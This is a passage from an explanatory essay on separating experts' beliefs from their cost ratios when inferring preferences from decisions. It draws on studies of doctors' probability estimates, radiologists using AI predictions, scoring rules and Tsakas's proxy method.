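On the scale of q her decisions look erratic, because she sends home a patient with a 31% risk and treats one with a 6% risk. An analyst who looked only at patients with a positive test would see her switch to treatment at 50% and infer a cost ratio of 1. One who looked only at patients with a negative test would see her switch at 5.9% and infer a ratio of 16. On the induced scale she switches at 20% in both groups, which gives the correct ratio of 4.

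The analyst can check part of this model against the records. If the doctor ignores the test, then among patients who are alike in every other respect, she treats those with a positive result exactly as often as those with a negative one. The analyst cannot check the model's other assumption in this way, which is that she knows how often patients who look alike to her are having an attack. Another doctor might also ignore the test, but consider the two mistakes equally bad and believe the odds of an attack are four times higher than they are. She would also switch at 20% on the induced scale.

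Laidlaw and Russell's assumption rules out that second doctor because her rule, though it belongs to the set, is not the best one in the set for someone with c = 0.5. A version of their model in which the decision-maker adds up the features with arbitrary weights also rules her out, since she still has to choose the best cut-off for the resulting score. Their models allow for neglected and badly weighted evidence, but not for a doctor who puts the cut-off in the wrong place because she has the wrong base rate. The analyst has to exclude her on other grounds.

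### When the analyst does not know what the doctor ignores

A busy doctor may skip some of the record without anyone knowing which part. Laidlaw and Russell also have a theorem for this case, but it requires more. The analyst needs a list of candidate sets of rules, such as one for each combination of features, and the doctor's set must be on the list. The doctor must use the best rule in her set, and the analyst must find a candidate rule that reproduces every observed decision. Real doctors make slips, and even one can leave no rule that fits. There must also be enough close calls on the doctor's induced scale.

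The remaining condition is about how similar the candidate sets are. A slight change in the doctor's c must not cause a jump in the disagreement between her rule and the nearest best rule from another set. Laidlaw and Russell show why this is needed with an example in which two features are always both positive or both negative. One person looks only at the first feature, has c = 0.4, and finds it best to say "yes" when that feature is positive. Another looks only at the second feature, has c = 0.6, and finds it best to say "yes" when that one is positive. They agree on every case that can occur, so no number of decisions can tell them apart, even though the first person considers a false negative 1.5 times as bad as a false positive and the second considers the reverse true.

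For combinations of features, it is enough that every other combination either gives each patient the same probability as the doctor's own combination does, or leads to rules that disagree with hers about at least some fixed share of patients. An analyst can look for troublesome pairs in advance by calculating the best rules for each candidate combination.

Even when all this holds, estimating c precisely takes many decisions. Halving the permitted error in c doubles the number of decisions required if the doctor's set of rules is known, and roughly quadruples it if the set is unknown. If the analyst chooses the smallest set of features that explains the decisions, the number required grows in proportion to the number of features the doctor uses, but only with the logarithm of the number in the record.

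### How accurate doctors' probabilities are

Whether any of these assumptions is reasonable depends on what experts believe. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues collected complete answers from 553 of the 723 American practitioners they approached between 2018 and 2019. For each scenario, the practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians took the correct ranges for these probabilities from the research literature.

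Morgan and colleagues had estimates from before and after the test, so they could also calculate the factor by which each practitioner multiplied the odds. The table gives this factor for a positive result, next to the factor the evidence supports. The values of k follow from the medians and the evidence ranges.

| Condition | Median estimate before testing | Evidence | Odds distortion (k) | Factor used for a positive test | Evidence |
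|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 5.5–12 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 17–26 | 44.3 | 13–33 |
| Blocked blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 2.4–11 | 21 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 25 or more | 9 | 9 |

An estimate made before testing already reflects the patient's age and symptoms, so an overestimate may come from the base rate or from the weight given to the symptoms. The typical practitioner gave a urine culture exactly the right weight but gave an exercise stress test about eight to ten times too much. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of breast cancer to a quarter or less, but the median practitioner did not change them at all. Morgan and colleagues warn that some of the good results may be artefacts, because someone who already puts the probability of pneumonia at 80% can't raise that estimate much.

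Just over half of the respondents were still in residency, the supervised training after medical school. Fully qualified physicians were somewhat more accurate in some of their estimates. Their median estimate for the probability of breast cancer before testing was 2%, compared with 5% for residents, but the evidence supports 0.3% at most.

The later Istanbul study, *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, compared physicians' answers with guidelines for three cancer screenings and three infections. The smallest overestimate was for a positive COVID-19 test.

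Given these surveys, b = q is a poor default for doctors. The surveys do not provide a single correction, because k ranges from 2.4 to more than 25 across four conditions and individuals differ widely. For the urinary infection, the middle half of the answers before testing ranged from 10% to 50%. To treat a doctor as wrong in a known way, an analyst would need figures for that doctor and that condition.

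Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, question whether the survey measured beliefs. They suggest that the practitioners may have known the true probabilities but stated higher ones because they feared missing a disease. If so, dividing the odds of the stated probability by the true odds gives the practitioner's cost ratio. Nixon and colleagues obtain ratios of 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for coronary artery disease. They consider these realistic, partly because an older study of physicians' attitudes to pneumonia implies a ratio of 14.7.

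Their division is the same one that defines k. If costs played no part in the answers, the result measures how wrong the practitioners' beliefs are, and if the beliefs are accurate, it measures the costs. The survey therefore doesn't separate beliefs from costs, although it might have been expected to.

Two of Morgan and colleagues' results suggest that costs cannot be the whole explanation. A practitioner who multiplied her odds by the same cost ratio before and after a test would appear to give the test the right weight, because the ratio cancels. The practitioners' answers fit that pattern for the urine culture but not for the stress test. The survey also asked about an unnamed disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a test that detects every case and is wrongly positive in 5% of healthy people. The median answer for the chance of disease after a positive result was 95%, but the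 correct answer is 2%. Because the disease was unnamed, the practitioners had little reason to fear missing it. Nixon and colleagues present their account as an untested hypothesis and accept that other errors may contribute.

### When feedback makes accuracy plausible

Weather forecasters are the usual example of a profession with good calibration. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain knows by the next day whether it rained, regardless of what anyone decided based on the forecast, and does this hundreds of times a year.

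Doctors seldom work under such conditions. Many never put a number on their uncertainty, and one participant told Morgan and colleagues that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". If a patient is sent home and then has a heart attack, they may go to another hospital, and the first doctor may never find out. When a treated patient recovers, the doctor may not learn whether the treatment was necessary. Medical training also lacks practice in probabilistic reasoning as part of clinical work, according to AHRQ, the US government agency for research on health care quality.

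The assumption of accuracy is more plausible for an expert who states probabilities, handles many similar cases, works where the base rate is stable, and soon learns the outcome whether she decided "yes" or "no". She must also compare those outcomes with what she expected. Someone who put the risk of breast cancer at 5% would expect 20 cancers among 400 women like the one in the survey, but there would be about one. If doctors really hold that belief, they are not checking it against their own cases. Calculators may help where they exist. Morgan and colleagues suggest that they are one reason the estimates for heart disease before testing were the least inaccurate.

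Good feedback supports the claim that an expert is calibrated, but the analyst needs separate evidence about which features she uses. The doctor who disregards age could learn the outcome of every patient she sees and still give a 24% chance to everyone with an abnormal tracing, because that figure is correct for the group as a whole.

### Inferring beliefs from known costs

An analyst who knows the costs can instead infer the beliefs. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, do this for classifiers that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Because pneumonia is rare in such data, engineers often weight a missed case more heavily than a false alarm during training, giving weight β to errors on images with pneumonia and 1 − β to errors on the rest.

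Caplin and colleagues model the classifier as a decision-maker that holds a probability p and reports whatever score a minimises its expected loss. With the standard logarithmic loss, that expected loss is

−βp ln a − (1 − β)(1 − p) ln(1 − a).

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a/(1 − a) = [β/(1 − β)] × [p/(1 − p)].

The weighting multiplies the odds by β/(1 − β), which is the cost ratio the engineers chose. With β = 0.99 the factor is 99, so an X-ray with a 2% probability of pneumonia gets a score of 67%. Dividing the odds of the score by the same factor recovers the probability.

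Caplin and colleagues tested this on 112,120 X-rays, training classifiers with β at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Before the correction, only the scores from equal weights (β = 0.5) matched the observed frequency of pneumonia, but after it the scores from the other two classifiers also matched.

The correction works because the engineers know β. An analyst who saw only a score of 67% could not tell whether it came from a probability of 2% with β = 0.99 or a probability of 67% with equal weights. The analyst could work out β from the true labels of the images, but only by assuming that the underlying probabilities were calibrated. Nixon and colleagues suspect that doctors inflate their answers in much the same way, but nobody set the doctors' weights, so there is no known β to use in a correction.

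In *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making*, Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2023) try to infer an expert's beliefs without knowing the costs. They use past decisions, rather than asking the expert, to estimate the expert's probability of a serious event, such as a released prisoner committing another crime. Their data are 9,580 first hearings before the New York State Parole Board, which refused parole in 6,962 of them. A statistical model estimates the chance of refusal from the prisoner's age, sentence, crime and other recorded features. They then use that chance to approximate the board's probability that the prisoner would reoffend.

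Falconer and colleagues argue that a refusal shows that the board thinks reoffending likely. But a cautious board will also refuse parole to people it thinks will probably not reoffend. Suppose it considers a wrongful release a little over twice as bad as keeping a harmless person in prison, so that its threshold is c = 0.3. If it is consistent, it will always refuse both a prisoner with a 35% risk and one with a 90% risk, and the method would assign both a probability near 100%. One of the paper's example prisoners, a 29-year-old convicted of driving under the influence, gets an estimate centred on 99%. That figure may show only that his risk was clearly above the board's threshold.

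The method has no term for costs, but it implies an assumption about them. In the random-threshold representation that Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo proved, the chance of a "yes" is the probability that the threshold lies at or below the risk. That chance equals the risk at every level only if the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. So the method is correct for a board whose cost parameter varies evenly over the whole range from case to case, which is a strange assumption about a parole board.

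The model correctly predicted about 79.5% of the decisions that Falconer and colleagues held back for testing, compared with about 73% for predicting a refusal every time. Neither figure tests the inferred beliefs. When the researchers changed only a prisoner's recorded ethnicity, the estimate shifted. The board may have believed that the risk differed, applied a different threshold, or read something in the case worker's report that is correlated with ethnicity and missing from the data.

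## Asking the expert for probabilities

An analyst who does not want to assume how the doctor's beliefs relate to the true probabilities can ask her to state her beliefs. For each patient, she states the probability of a heart attack and decides whether to treat. The analyst sorts the patients by stated probability instead of by q and finds where her decisions switch from "no" to "yes". If she states the belief she acts on, she treats whenever that number is at least c, so the switch point on this scale is c.

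The doctor who still assumes her former hospital's base rate had an observed threshold of 0.10, which made her cost ratio of 4 look like 9. But she gives patients at that threshold a 20% chance of an attack, so her threshold on her own scale is 0.20, which gives the correct ratio. Dividing the odds at 0.20 (1/4) by the odds at 0.10 (1/9) also gives her odds distortion, k = 2.25.

The stated probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as they are the ones she uses. Features she ignores and private information aren't a problem, because the number she states already reflects them. The method still needs cases with probabilities near the threshold. The doctor who ignored age would only state 4% or 24%, so asking her would not narrow the range for c.

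Correcting the stated probabilities before using them, by replacing each one with the share of those patients who really had an attack, would bring back the original error. Of the patients to whom this doctor gives 20%, only 10% are having an attack, so the corrected switch point is 10% and the inferred ratio is 9 again. Recalibrated probabilities are useful for judging how well a doctor diagnoses, but they do not show what her costs are.

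### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of answer from 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. For each possible finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history and the predictions of an AI model trained on X-rays.

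To estimate the costs, Agarwal and colleagues assume that a radiologist recommends follow-up when

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[c/(1 − c)] + ε > 0,

where p is the stated probability and ε is a random term for preferences that vary from case to case. This is the threshold rule in odds, with some scatter around the threshold. With AI predictions available, the median cost of a false positive was half that of a false negative. In the terms used here, the cost ratio is 2 and c is 1/3, so a radiologist with these costs recommends follow-up once the stated probability reaches about 33%.

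The estimate did not require knowing which patients had the condition. This is an advantage in radiology, where most chest findings have no definitive test. To measure accuracy, the researchers had to use the averaged opinion of five specialists as their standard.

By that standard, the radiologists' beliefs were wrong in ways that could have misled an analyst who saw only their decisions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but on average they did no better with its predictions than without them. They gave the predictions too little weight. In the best-fitting model, the weight is 0.26 when it should be 1, so a prediction that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 1.8. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

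When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' stated probabilities rose on average, although correctly combining the AI's probability with their own reading would have lowered them. If they also recommended follow-up more often, an analyst who assumed their beliefs were accurate might conclude that the AI had made them more afraid of missing something. Their stated probabilities make a change in beliefs the more likely explanation.

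A comparison between two groups in the same experiment suggests a difference in costs instead. The 33 staff radiologists of a Vietnamese hospital group stated an average probability of 25% and recommended follow-up in 40% of cases. Another 35 radiologists, recruited through companies that read scans remotely, stated an average of 24% and recommended follow-up in 23%. The decisions alone could not show whether the Vietnamese group simply thought disease more likely. Because the average probabilities are so similar, a lower threshold in that group is a better explanation. It is not certain, because averages don't show the probability at which radiologists start to recommend follow-up, and the two groups followed different schedules.

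The radiologists knew that all these recommendations were about past patients, and nobody was treated because of them. A false alarm may seem less serious when it sends no one for a biopsy, so the estimated ratio of 2 may not apply on a hospital ward.

The slider's verbal labels may also have influenced the answers. "Unlikely" covered 30% to 50%, and "possible" covered 50% to 70%. A radiologist who would call a 30% chance "possible" in an ordinary report might have put the slider above 50%, which would make the inferred c too high.

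### Better probabilities without fewer prescriptions

If doctors act on the probabilities they state, and their costs stay the same, teaching them to state lower probabilities should make them treat fewer patients. Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, looked for this effect in data from an earlier controlled trial. Clinicians at a university health service in Pennsylvania learned to judge the probability that a sore throat was due to streptococcal infection, while those at another in Nebraska heard a standard lecture. Both groups recorded each patient's signs, their estimated probability of infection and whether they prescribed antibiotics.

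*Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Poses, 1992) describes an example of such teaching. In that trial, 14 experienced physicians received a lecture, reports of how common the disease was, and statistical feedback from a computer program that taught a rule for predicting the infection.

In Pennsylvania, the clinicians overestimated the probability of infection much less after the teaching, but their antibiotic prescribing rose from 34.5% of patients (100 of 290) to 40% (90 of 225). This rise could be due to chance. If we treat every patient as independent, the counts are compatible with anything from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 14. So the teaching is unlikely to have reduced prescribing much, unless the patients who came after it were sicker. In Nebraska, neither the probabilities nor the prescriptions changed much.

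The second doctor from the opening example treats patients whose true probability is at least 20%, but she states 50% for a patient at 20% because her odds are four times too high. Suppose a course teaches her to state 20% for such a patient, and she goes on treating the same patients. The analyst would infer a cost ratio of 1 before the course and 4 after it, and would wrongly conclude that she had become more concerned about missed attacks.

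Perhaps her ratio was 4 all along and her earlier answers were inflated. Perhaps she now gives the answer she was taught but still acts on her old belief. She might also treat by habit, without using a probability. Poses and colleagues found no major change in how the patients' signs related to treatment, which fits any of these accounts. The teaching also didn't reduce the variation in prescribing between doctors. If the doctors had differed mainly because some overestimated the risk more than others, better estimates should have made their prescribing more similar.

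The radiology experiment's results are more favourable. Where the AI's predictions made the stated probabilities less accurate, they also led to more wrong decisions. But the radiologists gave their probabilities and decisions in the same interface, and someone who has just set a slider to 60% may feel obliged to recommend follow-up. Doctors in an emergency room aren't asked for a probability before they decide.

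### Noise in the stated probabilities

A doctor may report a clear belief carelessly, by rounding it or letting the slider slip. If her decisions follow her belief rather than her report, they will look inconsistent when the analyst sorts them by reported probability. The point where her decisions appear to switch can also shift, because very high and very low reports are more likely than moderate ones to contain a large error.

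For example, suppose the log odds of a doctor's beliefs follow a bell curve across her patients, centred on odds of 1 to 9, and half of the variation in her reports is bell-shaped noise. On average, her belief is then only half as far from the centre as her report. The arithmetic is the same as for the doctor who knew the base rate but gave the evidence too little weight. With c = 0.2, the switch point is at a reported 36%, and the analyst infers a cost ratio of 1.8 instead of 4. If a fifth of the variation is noise, the switch point is 23% and the inferred ratio is 3.3.

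The analyst can measure the noise by showing her the same cases twice, far enough apart that she has forgotten her first answers. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of reported log odds is the share of the variation that is not noise, which the analyst can use to correct the switch point. Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read each patient in four sessions at least two weeks apart, each time with different information. To study how beliefs changed, they used other radiologists' reports on the same patient to filter out individual slips, which materially changed the size of their estimates. In their cost equation, the random term represents varying preferences, but careless reports would produce the same scatter.

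### Reports that leave out what the doctor knows

A stated probability can also leave out something that the expert takes into account when deciding. Gunniya Prakash, Moon and Goris (2026), in *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, asked people whether a noisy image was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from 45 degrees and whether their confidence was high or low. In some blocks the image could have any of a range of orientations, and in others only two. Participants knew which kind of block they were in, which should have changed their confidence considerably. Instead, their confidence reflected how noisy the image was and not what they knew about the possible orientations.

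The participants did not state probabilities, and the researchers designed the task so that this knowledge could not affect the best decision. The result therefore does not prove that people use prior information when they decide and forget it when they report. A doctor who did so would mislead the analyst badly. Suppose she takes the 10% base rate into account when deciding whether to treat, but states a probability based only on the symptoms, as if attacks and other causes were equally common. For a patient at her threshold, the symptoms multiply the odds of an attack by 2.25. She would state odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%, and the analyst would infer that she considers needless treatment more than twice as bad as a missed attack.

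Some failures of this kind show up in the records. If the doctor acts on the probability she states and her costs are the same for every patient, nothing else about a patient should help predict her decision once the analyst knows that probability. If, among patients she gives a 20% probability, she treats most of those with chest pain but few of the others, either her costs differ between the groups or she left something out of the probability. This check cannot detect a doctor who leaves out only the base rate, because her stated odds are too high by the same factor for every patient. To find that error, the analyst must ask what base rate she assumes or see how her answers change when the base rate changes.

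### Reports that already contain the costs

The same check misses a doctor who raises her stated probabilities because she fears missing an attack, as Nixon and colleagues suspected the practitioners in the American survey did. If her cost ratio is 4, her threshold is at odds of 1 to 4. If she multiplies her odds by the full ratio, she states odds of 1 to 1 at that threshold. A doctor with a ratio of 10 who does the same multiplies 1 to 10 by 10 and also states 1 to 1. Every such doctor switches at a stated 50%, so the analyst concludes that they all consider the two mistakes equally bad.

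A switch at 50% for conditions with very different stakes therefore suggests that the doctors may be deciding first and choosing a number to match. The radiologists' median threshold of about 33% suggests that they did this only in part, if at all. A radiologist with a true ratio of 4 who doubled her odds when reporting would also switch at 33%.

### Paying for accurate reports

Economists try to prevent such shading by paying people according to how accurate their reports turn out to be. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a person who reports r loses an amount proportional to (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. With a belief of b, the expected loss is proportional to

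b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r².

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the report r is 2(r − b), where b is the expert's belief, so the expected loss is smallest when the report equals the belief. The expert therefore does best by reporting their belief, assuming they care only about the average payment.

Most people also dislike losing. In *Lossed in translation*, Offerman and Palley (2015) consider someone who believes an event has a 70% chance. Under their version of the rule, a report of 50% pays nothing whether or not the event happens. A report of 70% gains 0.64 if the event happens and loses 0.96 if it doesn't. That is worth 0.16 on average, but in their model it is worth −0.17 to a person who feels losses more strongly than gains. Reporting 60% is worth −0.05 to that person, so they report 50%. In an earlier experiment with 93 people and known probabilities, 15.3% of the reports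 were exactly one half, when only 5% should have been.

Reports of 50% can obscure the expert's threshold. If a doctor's threshold is 40% and she reports 50% for every belief between 35% and 65%, she will treat most but not all of the patients in that group, and the analyst cannot tell where in that range she starts treating. Loss aversion also moves more extreme reports towards 50%. If her threshold is 20% but she reports 30% for a patient at that threshold, the analyst will infer a cost ratio of 2.3 instead of 4.

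An unusually large number of reports at exactly 50% is a sign of this problem. One remedy is to ask the person about events with known probabilities, such as draws from an urn, and use the answers to convert later reports into beliefs. Offerman and Palley propose a quicker method that shrinks the losses in the payment table by a factor based on how loss-averse people typically are. In their experiment, this method recovered accurate beliefs, and fitting the factor to each person did no better.

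Agarwal and colleagues instead offered some of their radiologists a chance to win a fixed $120 bonus, and the chance rose with their accuracy. Because there is only one prize, how a person values larger and smaller sums matters less. These radiologists' responses to the AI's predictions did not differ significantly from those of the others.

### What a bet on an outcome reveals

A deeper problem with paying for accuracy is that it turns the report into a bet on the outcome. A bet's appeal depends on the probability of winning and on how much the person would value the money if they won. Economists call a person's utility, the value they place on money, state-dependent when it varies with the outcome.

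Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease from which he may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. The policy would leave her $90,000 better off if he stayed paralysed and $10,000 worse off if he recovered. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think the odds of recovery are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But she may enjoy money far more if he is well. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, the same indifference implies that she thinks his chance of recovery is only 10%.

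The quadratic scoring rule has the same weakness. When the loss in each case is weighted by what money is worth in that case, the best report satisfies

reported odds = believed odds × (value of money if the event happens / value if it does not).

A doctor might value extra money twice as much if her patient is having an attack, perhaps because she could face a lawsuit. At her threshold odds of 1 to 4, she would then report odds of 1 to 2, or 33%, and the analyst would infer a cost ratio of 2 instead of 4. This error arises only if the attack changes what the money is worth to her. If she cares deeply about the patient but an attack causes her the same loss no matter what she is paid, her best report stays the same.

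More bets would not solve the problem, because the analyst can always replace the person's belief with a different one and adjust the value of money in each case so that the predicted choices between bets stay the same. The two doctors with the same threshold illustrate this, since treating a patient is a bet that pays off if the patient is having an attack. Leonard Savage, whose theory is the standard account of how choices reveal probabilities, admitted in a letter that he had no answer to the problem.

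The usual approach is to assume that money is worth the same to the expert whatever happens. That assumption was fairly safe in the radiology experiment, where the patients were strangers from old records and the bonus depended on agreement with a panel. It is less safe for a doctor betting on her own patient. Asking for her probabilities without payment avoids the bet, but gives her no incentive to report her true beliefs.

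### Tsakas's proxy method

Tsakas asks the wife to bet on something else, which he calls a proxy. The proxy has to be connected with her husband's recovery, but she must not care about it once she knows whether he has recovered. In Tsakas's example, the husband is in a trial where he has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The wife knows the odds but not which he received.

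The analyst asks the expert how probable it is that the patient had the drug if he recovers, and how probable it is if he stays paralysed. She is paid according to a scoring rule, based on her answer for the outcome that occurs. For a given outcome, a dollar is worth the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo, so the value of money cancels out of both answers.

Suppose she answers 80% and 40%. The analyst now calculates her belief in three steps.

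1. Her overall probability that he had the drug must be 50%. If x is her probability of recovery while she does not know which he received, then 0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50, which gives x = 0.25.
2. The probability that he recovers and had the placebo is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05.
3. The placebo has a probability of 0.50, so her probability of recovery given the placebo is 0.05/0.50 = 10%.

A placebo should not change his chances, so she believed they were 10% before anyone mentioned the trial. Together with her indifference about the insurance, that probability implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

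An emergency room rarely has a suitable drug trial, but Tsakas shows how to construct a proxy. The analyst asks several cardiologists about the patient and puts a green ball in an urn for each one who says "heart attack" and a red ball for each one who does not. The analyst then adds meaningless balls, half of them green and half red, and draws one. Suppose it is green, and the analyst tells the doctor that half of the green balls are cardiologists' verdicts. (She must not know how many balls of each kind there are, or she could work out how the cardiologists voted.)

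The doctor then gives the probability that the ball is a real verdict, first assuming the patient is having an attack and then assuming the patient is not. If she answers 80% and 20%, x is 0.50. The probability that the patient is having an attack and the ball is meaningless is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, and dividing by 0.50 gives a belief of 20%. Neither she nor the analyst needs to know how good the cardiologists are. If she is at her threshold with this patient, her cost ratio is 4. The analyst could measure how much the value of money distorts her ordinary reports by asking these questions for a sample of patients and comparing her answers with those reports.

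### What the proxy method assumes

The calculation depends on four conditions.

- Once the doctor knows whether the patient is having an attack, she does not care which kind of ball it was. This could fail if she expected blame for ignoring a cardiologist.
- Some result of the proxy, here a meaningless ball, tells her nothing about the patient. In the drug example, this fails if she thinks that a placebo can help.
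- She accepts the announced probability of 50%.
- The proxy is related to the condition, so that her two answers differ.

The analyst can check only the last condition from the expert's choices, and only if the first one holds. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable, which economists use to replace an assumption they cannot defend with one they can. The analyst still has to make assumptions, but can look for a proxy that makes them believable. The method also works for a single patient, whereas Lu's theorem requires many choices made with different information.

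Small errors in the doctor's answers can noticeably change the inferred cost ratio. If the doctor says 75% instead of 80% for a patient with an attack, the calculated belief rises from 20% to 27%, and the inferred cost ratio falls from 4 to 2.7. The closer together the two answers are, the more an error of this size changes the result.

The calculation also assumes that she applies the rules of probability correctly. Tsakas lists errors in updating and difficulty reasoning about hypothetical cases among the remaining practical problems. The radiologists' mistakes with AI predictions suggest that experts make such errors too. A doctor who gives evidence half its proper weight in log odds would answer 67% and 33% instead of 80% and 20%. The calculation would then give a belief of 33% and a cost ratio of 2. The analyst can test for this by first running the procedure on an event with a known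 probability in which the doctor has no stake, such as a draw that has a 20% chance of success. If her answers imply 33% there too, the fault is in her reasoning about the proxy.

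## Changing the base rate, the stakes or the information

An analyst can change the base rate, the cost of each mistake, or how much the doctor knows about each patient, and see how her threshold moves. This can help separate her beliefs from her costs without asking her what she believes, because a wrong belief and an unusual cost can produce the same threshold but make it move differently when her situation changes.

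### Announcing the base rate

The doctor who still assumes her former hospital's base rate of 20% treats patients whose true probability of a heart attack is at least 10%, so her cost ratio of 4 looks like 9. Suppose the analyst convinces her that only 10% of arrivals are having a heart attack. She now starts from odds of 1 to 9, which makes her beliefs match the true probabilities, and her treatment threshold rises to 20%. This new threshold equals c, and dividing its odds by those of the old threshold gives her former k, 2.25. A doctor with accurate beliefs and a cost ratio of 9 would keep her threshold at 10%, because she already knew the base rate.

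This works if she accepts the figure completely and makes no other mistake. By announcing several base rates, each true of the patients she then sees, the analyst can check part of that assumption. For each base rate, the analyst records how strong the evidence has to be before she treats, where strength is the factor by which the evidence should multiply the odds. Suppose the doctor forms her belief according to

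ln(her odds) = β + w ln(base-rate odds) + v ln(strength of evidence).

Here w and v are the weights she gives to the base rate and the evidence, both 1 if she follows Bayes' rule, and β is a constant bias. She treats when her log odds reach −ln(cost ratio), so the evidence she requires is

ln(required strength) = −[β + ln(cost ratio)]/v − (w/v) ln(base-rate odds).

The required strength is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the base-rate odds. Its slope, −w/v, gives the weight on the base rate relative to the weight on the evidence. The cost ratio affects only the intercept, where its effect is combined with that of β. The table gives the required strength for three doctors.

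| Announced base rate | Cost ratio 4, accurate beliefs | Cost ratio 1, odds always 4 times too high | Cost ratio 4, half weight on the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 4.75 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The doctor whose odds are always four times too high might be giving too much weight to chest pain, which nearly all her patients have. No announcement will distinguish her from the doctor with accurate beliefs, because their lines have the same intercept and a slope of −1.

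The doctor who gives the base rate half its weight has a slope of −0.5, so the analyst can see that something is wrong. At a base rate of 10%, she treats when the evidence has a strength of 0.75, which makes the true odds 1 to 12. An analyst with data from only that base rate would infer a cost ratio of 12 instead of 4.

Even then, the slope does not show which weight is wrong. Her line also fits a doctor who uses the base rate correctly but gives the evidence twice its proper weight (v = 2). With no constant bias, that doctor's cost ratio would be 16. The analyst needs a separate measurement of v, for example from the probabilities the doctor states before and after a test.

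The calculation also assumes that v stays the same as the evidence gets stronger. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people usually revised their probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires. The shortfall did not vary with the base rate or the amount of data people had seen, which supports using a single v. But it was smaller when each piece of data was less informative. An analyst varying the strength of the evidence should therefore add more signs of the same kind rather than replace a weak sign with a strong one.

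### Separating costs from skill

Economists have used differences in the base rate for a related purpose. Hansen and McMahon (2013), in *Estimating Bayesian Decision Problems with Heterogeneous Priors*, separate a decision-maker's preferences from her expertise, by which they mean the precision of her own information about a case. In their model she sees a signal that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on 1 if the condition is present and on 0 if it is absent. In the terms used here, she says "yes" when the signal is at least

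1/2 − σ²[ln(cost ratio) + ln(base-rate odds)].

A higher cost ratio lowers this cut-off and makes "yes" more likely at every base rate, which Hansen and McMahon call a "shift". Greater expertise means a smaller σ, so the base rate matters less. An expert with better information says "yes" less often when the base rate favours "yes" and more often when it doesn't, which they call a "rotation". Someone with perfect information ignores the base rate, while someone with no useful information about the case says "yes" exactly when the base rate is at least c.

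Hansen and McMahon tested the method on simulated decision-makers who each made 200 decisions, with base rates between 20% and 80%. The researcher's figure for each base rate was off by up to 10 percentage points. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates were generally reliable if the researcher's figures followed the true base rates closely enough.

Hansen and McMahon also reanalysed Supreme Court votes. An earlier method assumed that a change in the base rate affects all judges in the same way. When they let each judge respond differently, the estimated differences between judges shrank, in some cases markedly. Their simulations had suggested that the older method exaggerates such differences when judges differ in expertise.

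The decision-maker in this model knows the base rate. If she instead multiplies all base-rate odds by 2.25, ln 2.25 is added to the logarithm of the cost ratio inside the brackets, and the analyst again infers a cost ratio of 9 when the true ratio is 4. The simulations could not reveal this problem because their errors were in the researcher's figures and averaged zero. The analyst can use the method to distinguish a cautious expert from an unskilled one, but not from one who consistently overestimates the base rate.

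An analyst who learns the patients' outcomes can find out whether a doctor misjudges her own skill. Suppose the doctor thinks the standard deviation of her signal is s when it is really σ. The analyst can estimate σ from how much more often the doctor treats patients who are having an attack than patients who are not. The doctor's response to the base rate depends on σ and also on s, because she uses s² to set her cut-off. The analyst can then use σ and this response to estimate s.

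### Why people adjust too little

In laboratory tasks, people often respond too weakly to a base rate even when they know it. In *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020) asked ten observers, three of whom co-wrote the paper, whether a faint striped pattern was tilted to the left or the right. The observers knew how likely a right tilt was (25%, 50% or 75%) and how many points they would get for each kind of correct answer. Each completed seven sessions of 700 trials, one for each combination of base rate and points tested. Locke and colleagues estimated how much weight each observer gave to the base rate and to the points, where 1 is the best weight for both. Eight of the ten gave both a weight below 1.

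A weight below 1 may have a cause other than a distorted belief. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, tested whether people adjust too little because they distort probabilities and sums of money in the way prospect theory describes. They estimated how each person weighted probabilities and money from 400 choices between lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $50 against a 90% chance of a smaller amount. The same people then looked for a target that could appear in one of two places, while the researchers varied how likely it was to appear in each place and the reward for finding it there.

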